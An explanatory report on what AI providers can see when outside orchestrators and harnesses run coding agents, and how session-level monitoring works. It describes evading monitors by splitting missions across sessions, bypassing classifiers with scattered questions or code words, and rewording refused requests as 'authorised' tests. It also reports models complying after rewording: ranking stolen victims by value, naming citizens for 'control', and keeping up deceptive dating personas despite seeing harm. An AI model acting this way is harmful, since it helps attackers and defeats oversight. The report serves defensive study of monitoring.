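# What AI Providers Can See When Third-Party Harnesses Run Their Coding Agents

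## How an outside program runs a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work, such as reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agent usually runs on the user's machine, while the model runs on the servers of the provider, the company that offers the model. The agent sends requests to the model over the internet and receives its replies, so the provider can see at least this exchange.

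Until recently, a person typed the requests to a coding agent, but now another program often sends them. That program can split a large job into dozens or thousands of small conversations, so the provider processes every piece but may never see the overall plan. How much of the plan the provider can still work out affects whether it can catch misuse and how much of its customers' ordinary work it must read to do so.

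### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An agent turns that text into action by running a loop, which OpenAI's Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for Codex:

1. The agent assembles a prompt. In Codex this contains standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, some facts about the setting (such as the folder the agent is working in) and the user's request.
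2. The agent sends the prompt to the provider's server, where the model generates a reply.
3. The reply is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for some action, such as running a command.
4. If it is a tool call, the agent carries it out on the user's machine. (A few tools, such as web search, can run on the provider's side instead.)
5. The agent appends the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.

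The loop repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives an example in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in one file. The model's first reply is a call to run the tests, and three fail. The second is a call to read the file and its tests. The third is a call to edit the file and rerun the tests, which now pass. The fourth calls no tool and tells the user that the bug is fixed. The user typed one line, but the model also received test output and source code that the user never pasted in.

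The model keeps no memory between these requests. Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, re-sends the conversation history every time. If each pass through the loop adds about the same amount of text, the total sent over *n* passes grows roughly as *n*²/2. Providers reduce the computation needed by reusing earlier results for the unchanged part of the prompt, but the conversation must still fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request. When a conversation nears that limit, the agent replaces the older part with a summary.

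A harness is the software that sends prompts to the model, runs the tools and returns the results. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses written by the model providers, while a third-party harness is written by someone else.

A session is a continuous exchange with a single conversation history. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that each session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones. The provider attributes each session to an account, the customer record behind a login or an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests). One account can have any number of sessions.

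### Launching the agent or replacing it

An outside program can control the loop either by repeatedly launching the provider's own agent and collecting its output, or by replacing the agent and calling the model directly.

Providers have built tools for the first arrangement. A script can start Claude Code with the command `claude -p` and a prompt, let it run unattended, and read the result as structured data. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* describes `codex exec`, the equivalent command for Codex. Anthropic also publishes the Agent SDK, a software kit that bundles a copy of Claude Code so that other programs can run its agent loop from within their own code.

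Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) describes Honk, an internal agent that runs Claude through the Agent SDK inside Spotify's own harness. Many Honk sessions run at once across the company's cloud machines. Honk changes the code, while a separate system, Fleetshift, identifies which pieces of software need the change, schedules the work and tracks its progress. Fleetshift acts as an orchestrator, the part of a harness that divides a job into tasks, assigns them to sessions and combines the results.

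OpenCode is an everyday example of a program that replaces the provider's agent. OpenCode's *Intro* describes it as an open-source coding agent with built-in support for many model providers. OpenCode's *Providers* covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as models that run on the user's own computer. The user chooses a provider, enters a credential and picks a model. OpenCode then writes the standing instructions, defines the tools, runs them and manages the history. The machine does not need any software from the provider. Providers differ on whether they permit this and with which kind of login. Anthropic, for example, does not let outside developers offer its subscription login in their applications.

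Replacing the agent and splitting up a job are separate choices. A developer can use OpenCode without an orchestrator, one conversation at a time, just as they would use Claude Code. Spotify has split up work both with its own agent and with Claude Code. *Background Coding Agents* (Spotify, 2025) describes the loop that the company wrote on top of model APIs before it adopted Claude Code. A user supplied a prompt and a list of files, and the loop edited and tested until the tests passed or it reached a limit of ten turns per session and three retries. Spotify's command-line tool can also switch between agents and models, according to *1,500+ PRs Later* (Spotify, 2025), so the pattern of a single company's traffic may soon change.

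### Sixty services, twelve sessions at a time

A company might have a product made up of 60 services, separate programs that each do one thing, such as handling payments or sending e-mail. All 60 use an old software library that the company wants to replace with a newer one. Replacing the library in all 60 services is the mission, and the company, which directs the mission, is the operator.

An engineer writes an orchestrator that holds a list of 60 tasks, one per service. It starts 12 sessions of a coding agent, all under the company's one account. Each session receives a copy of one service's code and a prompt telling the agent to replace the old library with the new one, follow certain rules, run the tests and then stop. When a session finishes, the orchestrator saves the changed code, records whether the tests passed, marks the task as done and starts a session for the next service. If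 a session fails, the orchestrator tries that service again or sets it aside for a person. At the end, the orchestrator merges the 60 sets of changes itself.

The session for the payments service contains the prompt, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and their output, and its edits. It may also contain information the engineer didn't mean to include, because Claude Code gives the model access to the recent history of changes to the code, a file of standing project instructions, and notes saved from earlier work. A line in any of these about "moving everything off the old library by March" would reveal to the model, and so to the provider, that the work on the payments service is part of a larger project.

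Unless something leaks in this way, no session contains the list of tasks. Only the orchestrator's records show that there are 60 tasks, which have failed, what the other sessions produced, and how the results fit together. Even those records may not include the reason for the move. The orchestrator can be as simple as a loop of a few lines that reads names from a file, in which case the plan never passes through a model.

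That depends on how the operator drew up the plan, though. Anthropic's *Best practices* suggests having Claude list the tasks, for example 2,000 Python files that need converting, and then running a script that calls `claude -p` once for each file. If an operator follows this advice, the provider has one session that contains the entire list. Claude Code can also divide the work itself by starting subagents, which each have their own context and report a summary to the session that started them. The provider's model then serves the coordinating session as well as the subagents. The 60-service company got its list from its own catalogue of services, so no such session exists.

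A project at Spotify resembled this example. Spotify needed to retire two heavily used datasets on which about 1,800 data pipelines directly depended. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* explains that staff found the affected code with an internal catalogue and code search, wrote a context file that mapped each old data field to its replacement, and used Fleetshift to roll out 240 automated pull requests (proposed code changes that await approval). At that time Honk could not look up documentation or dataset descriptions, and worked almost entirely from the context written for it. Spotify restricted it deliberately to limit what could go wrong, but this also meant that when an early version of the file left a mapping unclear, the agent guessed, often incorrectly.

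### Why people split the work

The most common reason is the context window. Anthropic's guidance notes that the window fills up fast and that a model performs worse as it fills, no longer using earlier instructions and making more mistakes. Spotify saw this in its home-made loop, which tended to lose track of the original task after a few turns, once the window was full. It advises its engineers to ask for one change at a time, because an elaborate prompt that combines several is more likely to exhaust the window or deliver a partial result. Even if the work on all 60 services fitted in a single session, that would be a poor way to do it, because each request includes the history. Without summaries, the session would send roughly 60 times as much text as 60 shorter sessions of equal length.

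Running agents in parallel also saves time. If one service takes 20 minutes, 60 of them take 20 hours in sequence, but an hour and 40 minutes when 12 run at once. Spotify reports that a Java migration across its backend services took three days, and that similar work used to occupy hundreds of teams for weeks or months. Anthropic has also used agents to migrate its own code. Anthropic (2026), a guide to large migrations, describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to translate the software tool Bun from one programming language to another, producing a million lines of code in less than two weeks. Claude Code's own workflow features did much of the coordination, but an outside orchestrator would divide the work for the same reason, which is that agents can translate the thousands of files in parallel.

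Splitting the work also limits the damage from errors. If the session for the e-mail service goes wrong, the engineer discards that session's changes and keeps the other 59 sets. Separate copies of the code stop parallel sessions from overwriting each other's edits, and the engineer can restrict each session to the few commands its task requires. The migration guide recommends a batch script that finds the remaining work by checking which translated files exist on disk, so that an interrupted run can resume where it stopped. A fresh session is also useful for review, because a model that sees only the finished change and the criteria for judging it is not swayed by the reasoning that produced the change.

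Before it used language models, Spotify was already sending automated changes to thousands of software components with ordinary scripts, and since mid-2024 about half of its pull requests had come from that system. When it adopted a coding agent, it replaced the script that made each change and kept the existing system for choosing targets and merging results.

Many short, similar, narrowly worded sessions from one account fit a pattern that the provider's own documentation recommends. The pattern alone is very weak evidence of anything improper, and flagging it as suspicious would mostly catch customers doing maintenance.

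### The same structure with a harmful purpose

An operator can put a harmful mission into an orchestrator just as the company put in its 60 services, give each session a task that looks like routine technical work, and assemble the results where the provider can't see them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case, in which a group designated GTG-1002 used a framework that gave Claude Code tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Claude did some of the work of dividing the mission into tasks, however, so part of the plan passed through the provider's model.

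A more careful operator would keep that part outside as well. Asking which programs are running on a server, and whether any are out of date, is normal for a company checking its own machines. The wording can be identical when the server belongs to someone else, and the orchestrator's list may be the only place that shows whose server it is.

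## What reaches the provider by each access route

Suppose the session for the payments service has reached its tenth request. The agent has read a dozen files, replaced the old library in four of them and run the tests, two of which failed. It now sends a request for the model's next step. The request has a body, which is the text the model reads, and an envelope of technical details that the provider uses to check the credential, bill the customer and return the reply.

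### The text the model reads

In Codex, as Bolin sets it out, the body contains:

- standing instructions for the model, either OpenAI's or a file that the user substitutes for them
- the name, description and inputs of every tool the model may call
- the limits on the agent's commands, including the folders it may write to
- the project's own instructions, which Codex gathers from several places
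- the current folder and the type of command line in use
- the task prompt
- the conversation so far, with the model's earlier replies, its tool calls and the output of each tool

By the tenth request, most of the text is in the last item. It includes the dozen files as the agent read them, the edits, and whatever the tests printed, which could include a database address or a customer's name in an error message. Files the agent never opened stay on the company's machine.

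The smaller items can also reveal a lot. The current folder in Bolin's example, `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`, contains his user name. If the orchestrator keeps its copies in folders with names like `/jobs/remove-old-library/payments`, every request reveals the mission. Users can also connect extra tools to Codex, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside software. Codex includes those tools' definitions in the request even if the model never calls them. An orchestrator that gives each session a tool called `mark_task_done` therefore reveals that a task list exists, though not what is on it.

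Because the agent re-sends the conversation each time, the tenth request contains the substance of the previous nine, unless the agent has summarised the older part. The provider also has the model's replies, since it generated them. It also has more of the model's reasoning than the operator does. OpenAI returns the reasoning to Codex as a short summary and an encrypted block. Codex sends the block back with the next request, and only OpenAI's server can decrypt it.

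Every harness has to include in its request whatever the model needs for the task, but a third-party harness can leave out everything else.

### The envelope

The credential identifies an account, which may not belong to the operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who stole AI API keys during their break-ins and used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

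The provider sees the network address of the machine that connects to it, which could be the engineer's laptop, a rented server or a company proxy that forwards everybody's traffic. From the arrival times, the provider would see 12 sessions start together and another start each time one finishes.

The envelope can also identify the client software. Claude Code attaches a random session identifier to its requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*. Requests from a subagent also carry an identifier for that subagent and, if it is nested, one for the agent that started it. On a direct connection to Anthropic, Claude Code by default also labels each request by type, for example as a turn of the main conversation or part of a workflow. It reports how many milliseconds each preceding tool call took, and it marks all requests for the same user prompt with a shared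 random number. A setting turns off the type labels, timings and prompt numbers.

When Claude Code itself divides a job among subagents, Anthropic can use these identifiers to reconstruct which agent started which. They don't help when an outside orchestrator starts 60 runs of `claude -p`, because each run has an unrelated session identifier. LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, a page of instructions for a program that companies use to manage their model traffic, describes a small example of this problem. Claude Code puts a per-session identifier in the field that LiteLLM reads as the customer's identity, so every session shows up as a separate customer unless the company adds its own label.

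Tracing, which is off by default, follows a job as it passes through several programs and can link the sessions. An orchestrator can pass its trace identifier to each Claude Code session it launches, and Anthropic documents that with tracing on, requests sent directly to its API carry the trace context. An engineer who ran all 60 sessions inside one trace, perhaps to find out why the migration was slow, would label them as parts of one job.

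Claude Code also starts its standing instructions with a short block containing the client's version and a fingerprint computed from the conversation. Users can turn the block off, but Anthropic says the setting is for compatibility with other software, not privacy, since a direct connection sends Anthropic the whole request anyway.

Documentation has not always covered everything the client sends. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that from April 2026, Claude Code checked whether a user with an active proxy had a Chinese time zone or a proxy address associated with China or a Chinese AI lab. It encoded the result in the standing instructions by changing the date format and replacing one apostrophe with a nearly identical character. A Reddit user discovered this. An Anthropic employee called it an experiment to counter unauthorised resellers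 and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs), and said the next release would remove it. Outsiders can check Codex more easily because OpenAI publishes its source code.

### Telemetry

Telemetry is data about the client's own operation, which it sends separately from the prompts. With a direct connection to Anthropic, Claude Code sends two kinds by default. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes the first as operational metrics on speed, reliability and patterns of use, with no code or file paths. The second is error reports, which go to Sentry, an outside error-monitoring company. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` turns off the metrics, `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` turns off the error reports, and a third setting turns off all traffic that Anthropic considers non-essential.

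Conversations go through this channel only if a user sends them. The `/feedback` command uploads the full conversation, including code. Claude Code also sometimes asks users to rate a session. This prompt records only the rating, but Claude Code may then ask permission to upload the transcript. When an orchestrator launches an unattended session, usually nobody is there to type the command or give permission.

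Before Claude Code's web-fetching tool opens a page, it sends the site's name, but not the full address, to Anthropic to be checked against a blocklist, even when another company serves the model. The general switch for non-essential traffic doesn't affect this check, which has its own setting.

*Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) distinguishes three streams of data from Codex: anonymous metrics that go to OpenAI, an optional export to the customer's own systems, and the prompts and responses in OpenAI's server logs. OpenAI's *Codex Telemetry* (2026) shows that the metrics include a label for how Codex was running, such as from the command line, in an editor, through `codex exec` or as a subagent. Codex's `/feedback` command sends a report only after the user confirms, and includes session logs only if the user also agrees to share them.

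Whether Codex sends metrics by default depends on how a program starts it. OpenAI meant metrics to be on in `codex exec`, and a February 2026 entry in its *Commit graph* (2026), a log of code changes, fixes a bug that had left them off. According to OpenAI's *feat(app-server): add an --analytics-default-enabled flag*, metrics are off by default for programs that embed Codex through a different interface, the app-server, but OpenAI turns them on for its own editor extension. In either case, users can turn them off in Codex's configuration file. Two orchestrators that run the same 60 tasks through Codex can therefore send OpenAI different amounts of telemetry even if no one changes a setting.

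OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that telemetry is off by default, but this refers to a separate, optional export. The export uses a common standard, OpenTelemetry, and sends data to a destination the customer chooses. Claude Code has a similar export. A company that turns on either export can record every command its agents run without sending those records to the provider.

Turning telemetry on or off doesn't change whether the provider can see a mission, because the metrics contain neither prompts nor code. For detecting misuse, the metrics are probably most useful as evidence that the official client is behaving normally. Their absence has become a point of dispute over third-party harnesses.

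### What stays with the operator

Like the orchestrator's task list, a file that passes between sessions reaches the provider only if someone puts it in a prompt or an agent opens it. If the agent working on payments writes a module that the e-mail service also needs, the provider sees the agent write it. The orchestrator can then copy the module into the e-mail service's folder without the provider knowing, and the text appears in the second session only if the e-mail agent reads it.

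The provider has seen all 60 sets of edits but not the merged result, so it doesn't know which sets the engineer threw away or how conflicts between them were resolved. It also doesn't see work by another company's model unless a prompt includes it, as when the provider's model reviews that model's code.

The provider also does not see what happens afterwards, such as whether the company puts the new code into service or abandons the migration, or whether, in a harmful mission, someone uses a list of outdated servers to break into them. It learns of such an outcome only if an agent takes part and the output returns to the model.

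The best record of the mission is usually on the operator's own disk. Claude Code keeps readable transcripts there for 30 days by default so that users can resume their sessions, and Codex also saves transcripts locally. An investigator could reconstruct nearly everything from these transcripts and the orchestrator's records, but neither program routinely uploads the transcripts.

### When sessions share a file

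Sessions that don't share context tend to repeat mistakes, so engineers often give them a common file of instructions or notes. Codex does some of this automatically. InfoQ (2026) lists `AGENTS.md`, a project's file of instructions for coding agents, among the inputs to Codex's first prompt.

Suppose the engineer adds a progress file to each of the 60 copies of the code and has the orchestrator keep it up to date. The file states the aim of removing the old library from all 60 services, lists the finished ones, and notes problems from earlier sessions. Every session reads it at the start. If each session then makes 30 requests that include the file, the provider receives it 1,800 times, and later versions show how much of the work is done. The provider could learn the overall plan from any one session, without linking it to the others.

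Splitting the work across sessions therefore hides the plan from the provider only as long as each session can do its part without seeing it. An operator can conceal a mission by giving each session just the facts it needs, but if those facts are incomplete, the agent has to guess, as Spotify's did when a mapping was unclear. The operator, or a program the provider can't see, must also coordinate the sessions, which could otherwise have used a shared file.

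Some operators leave that work to the model. In the same 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that ran much of its operation through workflows in Claude Code. The workflows relied on skills, which are files of reusable instructions that an agent loads as needed, and the human operator stepped in mainly to edit those files. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations from the group's planning, reconnaissance and attacks. It doesn't say how many it identified from the planning, so the case shows that planning material can reach a provider but not how much it helped identify the targets.

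The mission purpose given in a shared file may also be false. An operator can write that a server's owner has approved a security test, and the provider will receive that statement 1,800 times, but the repetition does not help it verify the statement.

### Four routes to the model

When an orchestrator launches the official agent and the agent connects directly, the provider receives the full body, the full envelope and, by default, telemetry. It receives more if the agent runs on the provider's own machines. Claude Code on the web copies the project to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and sends outbound network traffic through a proxy that logs it and checks it for abuse. Codex's cloud version runs in OpenAI's containers.

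A third-party harness with an API key sends the same kind of request body, but no official client adds session identifiers or telemetry. The provider still receives the credential, the network address and the time, plus whatever the harness's author chooses to include. The provider can still often recognise the harness from its standing instructions and tool definitions, which tend to be the same for every user.

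The third route is a cloud platform. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud both offer Anthropic's Claude through their own endpoints. The request goes to Amazon or Google, and the customer's agreement and bill are with that company. Anthropic doesn't answer the request, so it sees the prompt only if the cloud company passes it on. Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, sends Claude requests to Anthropic's infrastructure, even though the customer's agreement is with Microsoft.

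Claude Code's metrics and error reports are off by default on all three platforms, but metrics are on by default when a program that embeds Claude Code declares that it manages the connection. Anthropic says in its guidance for companies that use Claude through a third-party cloud that its usage telemetry contains no prompts or responses. Claude Code also sends the website check to Anthropic from every platform. Anthropic may therefore know that a Claude Code session on Bedrock looked up a particular site, even though Anthropic has not seen the prompt that led to the lookup.

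Codex can also run on Bedrock. AWS notes that where Codex sends its telemetry does not depend on where the model runs, so a company can send the telemetry to Amazon while OpenAI answers the prompts.

The last route is a reseller relay, which passes many customers' requests to a provider through its own accounts. Okta, an identity-management company, describes one whose customers change a setting in Claude Code so that requests go to the relay instead of Anthropic. The relay reads each prompt, picks an account from its pool and forwards the request. Some of the accounts are on Bedrock, and prompts sent through those go from the customer to the relay to Amazon.

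To the provider, a relay can look a lot like an ordinary company gateway, a server through which a business sends all its developers' requests. In both cases, many people share one credential and one network address. According to Anthropic's documentation, a gateway credential replaces the developer's own subscription login when it is used. The gateway must pass on the text and a few technical headers, but it can drop Claude Code's session and subagent identifiers.

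| Route | Who receives the prompts and tool output | Account and network address | Client identifiers and telemetry | Who holds the logs and who can act |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Official agent, launched by an orchestrator | The provider | The operator's account (or a stolen one) and the address of the agent's machine or proxy | Session identifiers. Telemetry usually on by default, but the user can turn it off | The provider holds its server logs and can refuse requests or close the account |
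| Third-party harness with an API key | The provider | The key owner's account and the address of the harness's machine or proxy | Only what the harness adds. No official telemetry | The provider, as above |
| Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | The cloud company. The model's developer sees them only if the cloud company passes them on | The customer's cloud account, known to the cloud company | Claude Code's version block goes to the cloud company. Telemetry to Anthropic off by default | The cloud company holds any logs and can close the account. The developer depends on its cooperation |
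| Microsoft Foundry, for Claude | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | The customer's agreement is with Microsoft | Telemetry to Anthropic off by default | Anthropic can examine and refuse requests. Microsoft controls the cloud account |
| Reseller relay | The relay, then a provider or cloud company | The relay's account and address. Only the relay deals with the customer | Whatever the relay forwards | The relay can log everything. The provider or cloud company can close the relay's accounts, but may not know who its customers are |

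The company that can read the prompts does not always know who the customer is. On the relay route, the business that could identify the operator is the one selling the access. Okta had to report its findings to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company used by some of the relays' websites. Cloudflare put a warning in front of one site but declined to act against another domain.

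### Received, stored and examined

"The provider can see it" can mean that the provider receives a request, stores it, or examines it. A provider receives a request in order to answer it, and stores the request if it keeps a copy afterwards. It examines the request when a classifier (an automatic detector) or a person judges its contents. Examination doesn't require storage, since a classifier can score the text while the model is answering and leave no copy. A stored request may also expire from a log without anyone having read it.

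Anthropic keeps Claude Code data from business customers for 30 days by default. It keeps individual subscribers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they let Anthropic use it to improve its models. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse, according to documentation that IntuitionLabs quotes. These logs contain prompts, responses and related data such as classifier outputs. A classifier score shows that software has examined the request, but does not show whether a person has. The customer's own staff may also read such records, since OpenAI's *Governance* explains that business customers can export their users' Codex prompts and responses for audits and security investigations.

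The library migration takes an hour and 40 minutes, so the provider would store all 60 sessions at once for about a month. If the company instead updated two services a month, the provider would receive the same tasks over two and a half years and, with the same retention period, would store only about two sessions at any time.

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no prompts or responses after answering, apart from stated exceptions. Codex re-sends the conversation with each request partly to serve these customers, for whom OpenAI stores the key to the encrypted reasoning but not the reasoning itself. The tenth request from the payments session therefore contains the whole session, and a classifier can assess it as a whole even though OpenAI's servers kept nothing from the first nine requests. To compare the payments session with the e-mail session, OpenAI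 would have to keep something from each.

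## Judging one session at a time

Session-level monitoring assesses each session only by its own contents. It has four layers: the model's own refusals, classifiers for requests and replies, probes of the model's internal activity, and later review of sessions that the other layers flag.

### Refusals

Providers train their models to decline certain requests. Refusing takes almost no extra resources, and the model can see the whole session. But the user sees the refusal and can reword the request and try again.

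In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building malware and fake login pages to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. In a Chinese surveillance case from the same report, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

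### Classifiers on requests and replies

A classifier is separate from the model that answers, so wording that keeps the model from refusing may still trigger the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early Anthropic system that used one classifier for prompts and another for replies to detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased computation by 23%.

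*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways around that system. A user could scatter a harmful question across several functions in a codebase and ask the model to reassemble it. Or a user could have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that its reply looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the prompt. These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

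Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the reply as the model produces it. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the rate for the older design (13 in 695,000). The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

To reduce compute, Anthropic added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the accurate one. A flag from the first classifier only triggers a second check, so the first can be oversensitive without annoying many users. The final version adds probes and uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier uses alone. If the older system's 23% is a fair baseline, that is a little under 1% of the compute used to run the model. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single method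 that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

The exchange classifier helps with the scattered question because the pieces are reassembled in the same session, where the classifier can read them together. It can't do this when an orchestrator asks for each piece in a different session.

These error rates apply to a narrow set of topics. Classifiers that cover more topics, including cybersecurity, interrupt far more work. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, switch the conversation to the less capable Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. That could be up to a hundred times the 0.05% rate, although the two figures count different things and a switch of model is milder than a refusal. Even so, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*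 reports that Fable 5's score on the same kind of science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its safeguards active.

Anthropic had also hidden some of Fable 5's safeguards from users, but made them visible after complaints. It told developers that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. By September 2026, according to an Anthropic help page, false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier language model development, but not for cybersecurity, the category that matters most for coding agents.

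### Probes inside the model

As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These represent what the model has worked out about the text so far, and a probe is a small classifier trained to recognise harmful activity in them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations for the current token, *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant, both learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The model has already done the expensive computation, so the probe adds very little. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw output over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. Google uses probes too: *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a team there with adding them to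 its live Gemini models.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that researchers at Reflection AI, an AI developer, built for agents that do security work. They trained it on the company's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 learned parameters, very few compared with a language model, and carries memory from token to token, so its score can reflect earlier messages as well as the current one.

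Older probes often learned from one label for a whole conversation. Reflection AI split its training sessions into chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk. If a user asks for something harmful and the model refuses, the request is labelled harmful and the refusal safe. The probe's score should therefore rise during the request and drop during the refusal. If the model later complies, the score should rise again, ideally before the agent runs the harmful command.

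The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor reduced the system's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. The researchers also replayed attacks designed against Beam, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply. They estimated that the probe cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%.

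The 5% limit would be too high for blocking ordinary customers, but the harmless sessions in that set were deliberately difficult, so the rate on everyday traffic should be lower. The labels are a more basic limitation, because Reflection AI's policy treats scanning a network or testing its defences as harmful only if the purpose is malicious, and the labelling model judged each chunk from the conversation up to that point. If nothing in the session suggests that a server belongs to someone else, the model's activations can't reveal that it does.

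A probe also needs access to the model's internals, so only the company running the model can use one. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock, that company is Amazon.

### Review after a flag

Real-time checks have to be fast and use little compute. A later review can use a slower model or a person, and can take the time to look up an institution or check a claim. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, along with every related exchange. Reviewers noticed that the work was to take place at a military research institute, investigated further, and uncovered a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models.

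Reviews like this contribute to many account bans. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and investigations, and 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code.

### When the session contains the harm

Judging one session is enough when the request would be harmful whoever made it, such as a request to write ransomware, or when the session reveals a harmful purpose. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models now block individual requests for ransomware development and mass data theft. Splitting up a job doesn't help an operator much if the provider blocks each piece.

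Over several weeks, a researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges were with two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The safeguards limited the help the researcher received but did not prevent the work.

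Cyberattacks are harder to judge this way, because security professionals do many of the same things with permission. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* examines files that one attacker left on a hacked server in 2026. The server's owner copied the files, which included full logs from Claude Code and Codex and evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies. The attacker presented the work as an authorised red-team exercise, a simulated attack that a company commissions to test its own defences. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the prompts could be as vague as "recon this" and that Claude worked out the technical steps.

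The logs contain ten policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex, across more than 1,000 sessions. It would be wrong to read this as a refusal rate of 1%:

- The session total covers both agents, and the recovered Claude directory also held harmless work by a software developer whose installation the attacker had stolen. OALABS calls all 1,000 "attacker sessions" in one passage, but elsewhere uses the same figure for everything it collected.
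- The count does not include every refusal. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, a weaker secondary account, says Codex also turned down several direct requests, such as scanning live targets without authorisation.
- The logs come from the attacker's side. If Anthropic or OpenAI flagged a session on their own servers without blocking it, the logs wouldn't show it.

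The logs do show that the blocks failed to stop the attacker, who usually got past them by rewording the request and stressing that the exercise was authorised. Both models were at least one generation old when OALABS published its analysis. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports a similar finding from Cisco's Talos security group, which studied logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini that other hackers had accidentally exposed.

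Most blocks in the OALABS logs came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. A company that pays for a security test doesn't need to know what criminals would pay for its files, so this request undermined the cover story within the session. Even so, when the attacker called the request "cyber security research", Claude ranked the victims by projected value in a report titled "Goldmine".

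OALABS ran into several Claude policy violations while building a tool to analyse the logs, so stricter blocking would have hindered the investigators too. OALABS argues that often the only difference between a red-team exercise and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report. That information is in a contract, which may never appear in the session. To deal with this, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program uses evidence from outside the session, vetting security professionals before giving them access to higher-risk features.

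### When every session looks ordinary

Sometimes the user doesn't need a cover story. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. That is at most about 94 messages per person, or fewer than seven a day, which is unremarkable for a dating app.

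Anthropic, which tracks the operation as GTG-15001, says the standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and that the deception and the money-making were "not visible from inside any exchange". But the instructions told the personas never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. A companion app might also tell a model to stay in character, but its users know they are talking to a program. The evidence of fraud was in the apps' advertising and in the studio's own systems, which charged people for more messages and mixed in real gig workers to make the apps convincing.

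Some harm did show up in individual sessions. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where people disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model reasoned that continuing was harmful but stayed in character anyway. A monitor that read the reasoning might have caught these exchanges, but it would have had much less evidence in the other sampled exchanges.

In two biology cases, by contrast, Anthropic's classifier could read the relevant technical content and let most of it through, as it was designed to. One researcher built an atlas of peptides (short chains of amino acids) from animal venoms and a program to generate improved versions. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered peptides that cause paralysis, some derived from export-controlled toxins. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national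 research programme and told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports.

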